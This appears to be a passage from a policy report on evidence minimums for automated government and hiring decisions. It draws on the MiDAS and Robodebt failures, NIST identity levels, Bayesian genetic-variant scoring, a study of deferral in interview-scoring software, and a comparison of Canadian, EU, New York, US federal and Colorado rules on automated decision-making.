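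The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its decisions. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate for determinations made by the computer. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases with some staff involvement, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives a broader total for people who had not appealed.

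| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (to May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Penalties that nobody had appealed (to August 2017) | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The 93% is best read as the share of findings that lacked enough evidence. A case-level minimum is supposed to prevent such findings. A reversal does not show that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it often had difficulty getting one. One plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages, though she said it was a mistake. The results were similar for misrepresentation findings that claimants appealed. Judges upheld only 8% of them, according to FOX 17's (2016) account of the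 state audit *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, by the Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2016).

The missing checks were a weekly wage record from the employer and an inquiry into intent. The U.S. Department of Labor tells states in its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16* to establish that conflicting information appears valid and relevant before they contact the claimant. The department still listed this letter as active in August 2026. Its *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1* adds that a state generally may not spread wages across a quarter if it lacks the information to assign them to particular weeks.

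Michigan had received similar advice from a consulting firm, CSG, which suggested that an examiner review the system's recommendations but also recommended spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. According to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, agency lawyer Stephen Geskey said he had recommended against the fraud decision rules and nobody had listened. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often.

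The strongest defence of MiDAS is that claimants had several chances to correct it. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors (published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). It found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money. It also found that no clearly established law made this process inadequate, but it did not decide whether the notices violated the constitution.

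But a right of appeal protects only people who learn about the decision in time and can answer it, and even a prompt appeal may not stop collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September, after reviewing what he had sent, it declared its findings void and returned the money.

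The agency had little financial reason to demand better evidence. Michigan Public (2016) reported that penalties and interest paid by people accused of fraud had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The errors cost the state money much later, when a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

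### Australia: an accurate total for the wrong period

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging on a much larger scale. The tax office knew each person's annual earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. From 2016, if a recipient did not supply fortnightly figures, the Department of Human Services spread the annual total evenly and treated any excess over the reported earnings as undeclared income. A Senate committee reported in 2017 that the department had gone from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week.

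The department achieved that speed largely by no longer finding out what people had earned. Previously, its officers could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements that were sometimes years old, and the department used the averaged figure if they couldn't.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's agreement. A decision-maker could not have been satisfied from the averaged figure that Deanna Amato owed anything. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had already agreed to refunds, and the court approved a further A$112 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

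The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers had advised officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might be unlawful. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the person | She deliberately misled the agency | She received too much in particular fortnights |
| Evidence | A wage discrepancy, and often no reply | Annual income, spread evenly |
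| Tier for that claim | Single-source for the wages, none for intent | Single-source for the annual total, none for the fortnights |
| Who had to disprove it | The claimant, within 10 or 14 days and then on appeal | The recipient, with old payslips or bank statements |
| Missing check | Weekly wages from the employer, and an inquiry into intent | Fortnightly pay from the employer or bank |

A case-level minimum has to name the fact the decision depends on, such as pay in a given fortnight, before it sets a tier. Requiring a higher tier of evidence for the same figure would not have fixed either system. Even if an auditor had confirmed every Australian's annual income to the dollar, the debts calculated by averaging it would have been just as wrong.

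### Set combinations: checking identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets case-level minimums in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), which federal agencies use to establish that people who apply for an online account are who they claim to be. NIST grades identity documents by how hard they are to forge and how carefully the issuer checked the holder:

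- **Fair**, such as a bank or phone account
- **Strong**, such as a driving licence
- **Superior**, such as a passport with a chip that holds digitally signed data

An agency starts with an impact assessment of how much harm would follow if an impostor got through. Low, moderate and high impact correspond to identity assurance levels 1, 2 and 3. The agency can adjust the level for reasons such as privacy or ease of use, if it documents why.

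At level 1, one piece of fair evidence is enough. Level 2 requires either one fair piece and one strong piece, or one superior piece. Level 3 also requires a stored biometric, such as a photograph or fingerprint, and an in-person session with trained staff. At every level, the agency or its contractor must also check that each document is genuine, compare its details with a reliable source, and confirm that the applicant is the person it describes, for instance by comparing faces. This last check is needed because a stolen passport, though superior evidence that its owner exists, doesn't show that the applicant is the owner.

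Under this scheme, several pieces of weak evidence do not add up to strong evidence. Five phone and bank accounts do not count as a strong document, so an applicant cannot reach level 2 with them, however consistent they are. This rule is sensible if one fraudster could open all five accounts with the same stolen details. But it is harsh on people who have no passport or licence, so NIST also describes trained staff, called trusted referees, who can help applicants without the usual documents.

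### Combined odds: classifying a genetic variant

Geneticists face a similar problem when a patient has an unusual DNA sequence, or variant, and they must decide whether it causes disease. American guidelines from 2015 graded each finding by strength and listed combinations that were sufficient. Tavtigian and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, translated those grades into likelihood ratios:

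| Strength of finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Very strong | 350 |
| Strong | 18.7 |
| Moderate | 4.33 |
| Supporting | 2.08 |

Each ratio is the square root of the one above it, so two strong findings count as much as one very strong one. A finding that suggests the variant is harmless divides the odds instead of multiplying them. Tavtigian and colleagues start from a 10% probability that the variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9. They call the variant "pathogenic" if the final probability is above 99%, "likely pathogenic" from 90% to 99%, of "uncertain significance" from 10% to 90%, and "likely benign" or "benign" below 10%.

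Suppose a laboratory finds three things about a variant:

| Finding | Ratio | Combined ratio | Probability that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | 10% |
| Experiments show that it damages the protein (strong) | 18.7 | 18.7 | 67.5% |
| Large population databases don't contain it (moderate) | 4.33 | 81 | 90.0% |
| Prediction software rates it as harmful (supporting) | 2.08 | 168 | 94.9% |

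The laboratory would report the variant as likely pathogenic. Another moderate finding would raise the probability to 98.8%, just short of "pathogenic", and another strong one would raise it to 99.7%. A strong finding against pathogenicity would lower the combined ratio to 9 and the probability to 50%, and the laboratory would have to report the variant's significance as uncertain. The 2015 guidelines advise doctors not to base treatment on such a variant, so a patient should not have preventive surgery because of it.

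Writing the grades as numbers exposed two faults in the original rules. The guidelines classed a variant with two strong findings as pathogenic, but the model gives it only a 97.5% probability of being pathogenic. They classed a variant with one very strong and one moderate finding as only likely pathogenic, although its probability is 99.4%. The other 16 combinations fitted the model.

The numbers depend partly on judgment. Tavtigian and colleagues chose the value of 350 so that the model would match the experts' existing rules, and the 10% starting point is an assumption. In the model, eight supporting findings equal one very strong finding, but results from eight prediction programs trained on the same data would be weaker evidence because the programs would make many of the same mistakes. NIST's fixed combinations guard against counting such overlapping evidence as independent, but they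 also ignore some useful evidence.

The benefits agency could use the same arithmetic with an upper limit on what related records can contribute. Suppose an employer's weekly payroll record shows pay in a week when the claimant reported none, and that this happens for 95% of claimants who hid wages and 2% of the others. Its ratio of 47.5 raises the probability from 10% to 84%. A matching bank deposit with a ratio of 5 would raise it to 96%, just above the 95.2% that the agency derived from the costs of error. This would establish only that she was paid, and the agency would need separate evidence of intent before accusing her of fraud.

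### What to do below the minimum

A case that falls short of the minimum does not have to end in either a penalty or a dismissal. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, propose a range of outcomes for payments that includes allowing them with extra controls, asking for more proof, review, hold and rejection, as well as a separate result for stale or unknown evidence. They work for a company that sells such a system, and the design is more useful here as a list of options than as evidence that it works. For suspected fraud, the benefits agency has four main choices:

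| Action | When it suits | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more | A particular record would settle the matter, such as weekly pay | It continues while the agency asks the employer and the claimant |
| Send the case to a person | Records conflict, or the question is one of intent | It continues unless that person finds enough evidence |
| Hold | The missing evidence will soon arrive, or a data feed is broken | It continues, and the software postpones the decision |
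| Refuse to make the finding | Nobody can obtain the evidence, or getting it would cost more than the sum at stake | It continues, and the file records the claim as unproven |

The last column matters most because an agency that "holds" a case by stopping payment has already acted on the weak evidence, and the claimant suffers the harm that the minimum should have prevented. The default is different for a new application. Refusing payment hurts the applicant, so the agency may need to pay provisionally while it waits. In both situations, the agency should choose the default whose mistakes are easier to repair.

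Evidence that is too weak for a penalty can still justify a smaller step. Jia and colleagues argue that a score from software that detects AI-generated images may be good enough to decide which images a person should examine first, but far too weak for a public accusation. Michigan's discrepancies were reasonable grounds for phoning an employer.

The agency also needs to know afterwards which evidence it used. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard record of each automated decision's inputs, rules, confidence, timing and any human override, with the fullest records for high-stakes decisions. Its "evidence tiers" grade how much the system logs, so a decision based on one airline booking can be fully logged and still rest on weak evidence. The complete log does let a reviewer find every other decision with the same weakness.

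### When software declines to judge an interview

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) measured what happens when automated job-interview software defers cases with too little evidence. A language model wrote 540 answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers showed the required skill, some described bad practice, and some left out the information needed to tell. Each came in three wordings. An assessment could end with a recommendation to advance the candidate, a recommendation not to, or a deferral.

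The simplest method gave scores from 1 to 4 and deferred the middle range. An "evidence-aware" method instead classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. A further version checked that the passages it quoted appeared in the answer. The combined method also tested stability. If the three wordings of an answer meant the same thing but didn't all get the same recommendation, the software deferred all three.

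The table gives results for two sets of 216 answers, one for validation and one that Alsayed held back for the final test. "Disagreement" is the share of the software's recommendations that differed from the reference answers.

| Method | Decided (validation) | Disagreement | Deferrals | Decided (final test) | Disagreement | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 66.7% | 6.2% | 72 | 71.3% | 1.95% | 62 |
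| Evidence-aware | 91.7% | 13.1% | 18 | 92.6% | 4.5% | 16 |
| With quotation check | 88.9% | 13.5% | 24 | 90.3% | 4.1% | 21 |
| Combined | 76.9% | 9.0% | 50 | 85.2% | 3.8% | 32 |

On the validation set, the combined method made 11 fewer recommendations that disagreed with the reference than the evidence-aware method did, but 32 more deferrals, or about three for each disagreement avoided. On the final test, it avoided two disagreements with 16 more deferrals, or eight for each. An employer who thinks that wrongly rejecting someone is five times as bad as arranging a second interview would favour the combined method based on the validation results and the evidence-aware method based on the final test.

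The stability test is useful only if it identifies bad recommendations better than chance. On the validation set, it deferred 26 recommendations, of which 11 (42%) disagreed with the reference, compared with 13.5% of recommendations before the test. On the final set, it deferred 11, of which 10 had agreed with the reference. All ten came from groups in which the software had recommended advancing two wordings and deferred the third, so the test deferred two sound recommendations because of one deferral. Requiring only two of the three wordings to agree would have kept them, though it might also have let more errors through.

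The reference answers were provisional, and Alsayed prepared them with AI assistance, mostly from the same family of models that wrote the interview answers. A disagreement is therefore not necessarily an error, and agreement may reflect tendencies the models share. No real applicants took part, so the experiment cannot show which method would choose better employees. The simple scores had the lowest disagreement in both sets partly because they left about three answers in ten undecided, and those were probably the hardest. An organisation should therefore publish its deferral rate next to its error rate.

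### What deferral costs

Deferred cases need staff to review them. If the benefits software flags 1,000 people and defers 15% of them, a caseworker who reinvestigates one a day needs 150 working days to finish. If the agency does not hire that caseworker, the cases will pile up, and managers will be under pressure to loosen the minimum or approve cases in bulk. The agency should estimate the number of deferrals before it sets the minimum, and say in advance what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time.

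Delays also affect some people more than others. People with several short jobs, recent moves or names that officials spell in different ways have less tidy records, so software will probably defer their cases more often. A deferral does little harm if payments continue in the meantime. But it can amount to a rejection for an applicant waiting for a first payment or a job offer, because rent falls due and employers fill vacancies. An agency can check for this by comparing deferral rates and waiting times between groups, as it already does for errors.

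Asking claimants for more evidence shifts the work to them. Robodebt recipients had to search for old payslips, although employers and banks could have given the department the same information. Under a fairer rule, whoever can get the record most easily should get it. If a claimant doesn't answer, the claim should stay unresolved unless the agency can show that she received the question.

### Evidence or a signature

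Many agencies send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and some laws give people a right to such a review. The review improves the decision only if the reviewer has information the software lacked or judges the same facts differently. In Michigan, staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS. A reviewer who applies the same rules counts on the corroboration scale as a second source that copied the first.

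The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on averaged wages, which a person following the agency's rules would have accepted. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in another 7.5% it considered information that arrived after the decision. So more than a fifth of the reversals came from facts that a later or more persistent reviewer could have had the first time. The agency reversed 47.5% of the findings with staff involvement, compared with 93% of those the computer made alone, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed.

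It can be hard to tell whether a person reviewed a decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But the system's log showed stages marked "batch", meaning automatic, that had changed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A caseworker who approves most files without reading them is no better than a lenient auditor, and her signature adds little to the vendor's own word. The way an agency organises the work can encourage this. CSG's proposal for Michigan would have required examiners to get a manager's consent to contradict the system's recommendation, but not to accept it. The benefits agency could reverse this by requiring a caseworker who confirms a suspension to name the record that convinced her, and by letting her reject one without permission. It should also give her the authority and time to call employers.

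If caseworkers rarely overrule the software's flags, the software may be good, or nobody may be checking it. The agency can find out which by mixing files with known errors into the caseworkers' ordinary work, much as it plants faults for its testers. If caseworkers approve 15 of 20 wrong suspensions, the agency should stop counting their signatures as evidence until it has changed how they work.

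## What laws and public bodies require

No major law on automated decisions would require the benefits agency to reinvestigate 299 suspensions or to keep wrongful suspensions below 1 in 100. The laws mostly specify who must check a system and what they must document, and leave the acceptable error rate to the organisation that builds or uses it. How much evidence a law secures therefore depends heavily on what triggers it, who decides whether it covers a system, and what happens if nobody produces the evidence.

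| Rule | Trigger | Evidence required | Who classifies the system | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software makes or supports a federal decision about someone's rights or interests | The department's own tests, plus an expert review from Level II | The department | The department may not launch the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 (from December 2027) | An AI system has a use on the Act's high-risk list | In most cases, the provider's own assessment | The provider | The provider may not sell the system, and risks a fine |
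| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | None, but usually a right to human review | The organisation that makes the decision | The person can complain or sue, and the regulator can impose a fine |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool largely determines a decision | An independent bias audit from the past year | The employer | The employer may not use the tool, and risks a fine |
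| US federal memo M-25-21 | An AI output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects | The agency's own tests and impact assessment | The agency | The agency must stop using the system or grant a waiver |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Software materially influences a decision about a job, loan or similar matter | No audit, but notice, reasons and human review | The company that uses the system | The attorney general can take action |

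In every row, the organisation that builds or uses the system makes the first decision about whether the rule applies.

The requirements also apply to different systems. The EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Canada's directive expressly includes rules-based systems. Article 22 covers any kind of software, but only if no person takes a real part in the decision.

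### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees the Canadian government's administration, issued its directive in 2019. The directive binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions such as who may enter the country or receive a benefit. The government amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for complying with Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

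The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* leaves out some important systems by excluding the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit, and systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified.

A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

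- data: 55
- impact on people and the environment: 52
- the project: 22
- the system: 17
- the algorithm: 15
- the type of decision: 8

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce the risk, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

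Suppose the benefits software has a risk score of 90, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there if it earns 61 points for risk reduction (79%). If it earns 62 points (81%), its risk score falls by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to Level II, where it can make decisions without a person. The same deduction lowers the level of any system with a risk score from 87 to 99 or from 129 to 149.

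Because the points are added together, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be placed at Level II. Real systems with such severe effects usually handle personal data, so they would score higher. A rule that put every system with a very high impact at Level IV would still be safer, because low scores elsewhere could not offset the impact. For the same reason, the agency should not let an average hide an untested notice period.

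The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about reducing risk, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on questions about risk the department benefits from not knowing, because its risk score is lower. If the department in the example doesn't know answers that would have added 10 of its 90 points, its score falls to 80, or 47%, and the software again drops to Level II. Srivastava's R-BED would treat the unknown answers as unresolved.

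### What the four levels require

The levels differ in who reviews the system, who makes the final decision and who approves the launch. This table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The proposals that led to the 2025 amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would change these requirements only by having an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels.

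| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may make it | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

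The experts may be academics, researchers at a non-governmental organisation, government specialists or contractors. The department selects them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and may pay them. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. The directive doesn't require reviewers to rerun tests or reinvestigate decisions. A reviewer who only reads the department's documents can find a poor test plan, but hasn't independently verified an error rate. Under the 2023 text, a department could replace the review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

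Testing requirements are the same at every level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI, summarises the current duty as testing the data and model for accuracy and bias before launch. The 2023 text mentioned bias and other unfair effects but not accuracy. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule. The directive does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases, so a department can comply whether it tests 20 cases or 2,995.

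One published assessment covers employment insurance software that, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), identifies cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the software scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. That put it at Level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants. Officers recalculate if a claimant asks about the file, but someone who doesn't know about the software has less reason to ask. The 2024 proposals would require notice at Level I too.

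### Whether Canadian departments comply

No public review appears to have measured how many federal systems meet the directive. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned immigration systems. The immigration department may use more automated systems than other departments, or it may be better at publishing its assessments.

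The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the secretariat had not routinely verified compliance before. The review proposed that before each system launches, an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how it meets the directive. It also proposed that the secretariat publish a yearly overview. The summaries are self-attested, and an official's approval can't confirm a system's error rate if nobody has measured it.

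Since November 2025, Canada has also had a public register of government AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) counted over 400 systems at 42 institutions. Das and colleagues examined all 409 entries and found that 86% described internal uses and 24.4% did not specify their data. Many entries did not mention possible errors, and few explained how staff learn to interpret the output. The study covered what departments disclosed and did not test the systems or check whether they comply.

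Comparing the number of register entries with the number of assessments does not give the compliance rate, because many entries are for tools such as chatbots and document search, which may not support decisions about individuals. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment where one is available. If the register also marked which systems fall under the directive, a missing assessment could indicate non-compliance.

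### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to public benefits. Before a provider can sell a listed system, Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's rules, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. In seven of the eight areas, including public benefits, the provider does this assessment itself. It examines its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

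The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. A provider that has done so may choose to assess itself. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing law for the product, which often requires an outside assessor.

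The Act relies on providers, according to its preamble, because professional certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind and because the risks differ from those of ordinary products. The preamble describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable for at least an initial phase. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new Act.

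A provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk despite having a listed use, for instance because the system only prepares a file for a person to assess. The provider must document its reasons. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the benefits vendor, whose software predicts which claimants are committing fraud, would have difficulty claiming it.

Supervisory authorities can demand the documents, reclassify a system and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company, the lower amount is the limit, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. If skipping proper tests saved that vendor €60,000, it would gain money on average unless authorities caught more than 1 such vendor in 10. Self-assessment therefore depends on inspections, but the Act doesn't set a minimum number.

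These duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU adopted amendments that postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People whom these systems misjudge before December 2027 therefore can't rely on the Act's high-risk rules. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The European Disability Forum objected that the amendments remove several obligations and weaken the protection of fundamental rights, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*.

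The Act also sets a minimum for individual cases. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. Both people may be looking at the same blurred photograph, because the Act doesn't require either to consult a different kind of evidence.

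### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* lists the exceptions: explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, and a law that authorises it. When the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

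A benefits agency would normally rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions authorised by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves the details to whoever drafts the law. A country could satisfy the article with a strong duty to check wage records or a much weaker right of appeal.

Organisations could once avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having software produce a score and a person make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this practice in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

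Regulators have also tried to define what counts as real human review. Under July 2025 guidance from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the software didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A caseworker who sees only the software's flag can't do this. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight (Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025)).

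Article 22 can entitle a claimant to a reviewer but doesn't set how much evidence the reviewer needs. However, it is the only rule in the opening table that would let a person challenge a decision under current EU law without first showing that the software counts as high-risk AI.

Britain inherited the GDPR, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the general prohibition in Article 22 while keeping safeguards, according to the law firm Freshfields. Blakes (2026), a Canadian law firm, says Quebec's rule is broader in one respect, because organisations must notify people of any decision made exclusively by software from their personal information, even if its effects are small. On request, they must give the reasons and let the person present observations to someone who can review the decision. As with Article 22, adding a person to the process can exempt a decision from the rule.

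### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, goes further than the EU AI Act by requiring an independent audit. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. However, the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat.

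The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for their combinations:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women for interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this figure but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool under that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

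The audit also does not test whether a tool finds good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for that, but its ratios would be close to 1. The law does not require tests for age or disability bias either.

The law's most serious weakness is how it defines the tools it covers. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that says its recruiters consider the score along with other factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

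Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Because of it, applicants can't use the absence of documents against an employer.

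Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not define key terms, such as "independent auditor", clearly enough. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and vendors.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 was weak. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city's consumer department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Complaints would probably be rare even if violations were common, because rejected applicants seldom know that software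 was involved.

Penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation. The total could add up, but the Comptroller's findings suggest that few employers would expect to be caught.

### US federal agencies and Colorado

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the memo's minimum practices:

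- test the system before deployment, under conditions like those of actual use
- complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, possible harms and the results of an independent review
- monitor the system in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to step in
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal
- ask users and the public for feedback

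The independent reviewer can work for the same agency. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can document why a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

If evidence is missing and an agency can't meet the minimum practices, the memo requires it to stop using the system. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, for example if compliance would increase risk overall or seriously hinder critical work. The officer must record the reasons and report the waiver to the White House. A waiver can be sensible for a system that protects lives and has no substitute, but the officer works for the agency that wants the system. The memo also binds only federal bodies, so Michigan could have launched MiDAS without meeting any of these requirements.

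Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a much broader law, would have required companies to conduct yearly impact assessments of systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. After businesses objected to the cost and the unclear duties, the legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027. It drops the impact assessments but keeps duties to the people affected, such as notifying them, explaining unfavourable decisions, correcting wrong data and providing human review.

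A rejected loan applicant in Colorado may therefore be able to correct a false income figure. But if the model misjudges a whole group of applicants, none of them can easily discover this from their own file. An impact assessment might have revealed the problem, although the company itself would have conducted the assessment.

### Rules for developers of the most capable models

Illinois has the strictest requirements for companies that build the most capable AI models. SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. How much assurance these audits add will depend on which AI Assurance Level they reach.

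California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to have their AI models certified without requiring it. The attorney general would license private bodies to certify models, and a developer could use a certificate as a defence if someone sued over injury or property damage. This would also encourage developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person could lose a claim because a certifier had made a mistake.

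The AB 1405 bill would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Buyers could then check an auditor's record of complaints, though enrolment would not guarantee competence. Illinois will need something similar, because a yearly audit requirement creates demand for poor auditors as well as good ones.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that no court can enforce. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

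| Measure | Must a developer have an outside check? | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Legal obligation |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No | A defence against some lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 | No, but those who audit must enrol | Auditors' reputation |
| White House accord | Only by its own promise | The developer's reputation |

The accord could still produce useful evidence before 2028, because the companies have made a specific promise that outsiders can check. If a company has not named an auditor after a year, its silence will be informative in a way that a New York employer's is not, because the company publicly agreed to have one.

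### Mandatory checks or self-assessment

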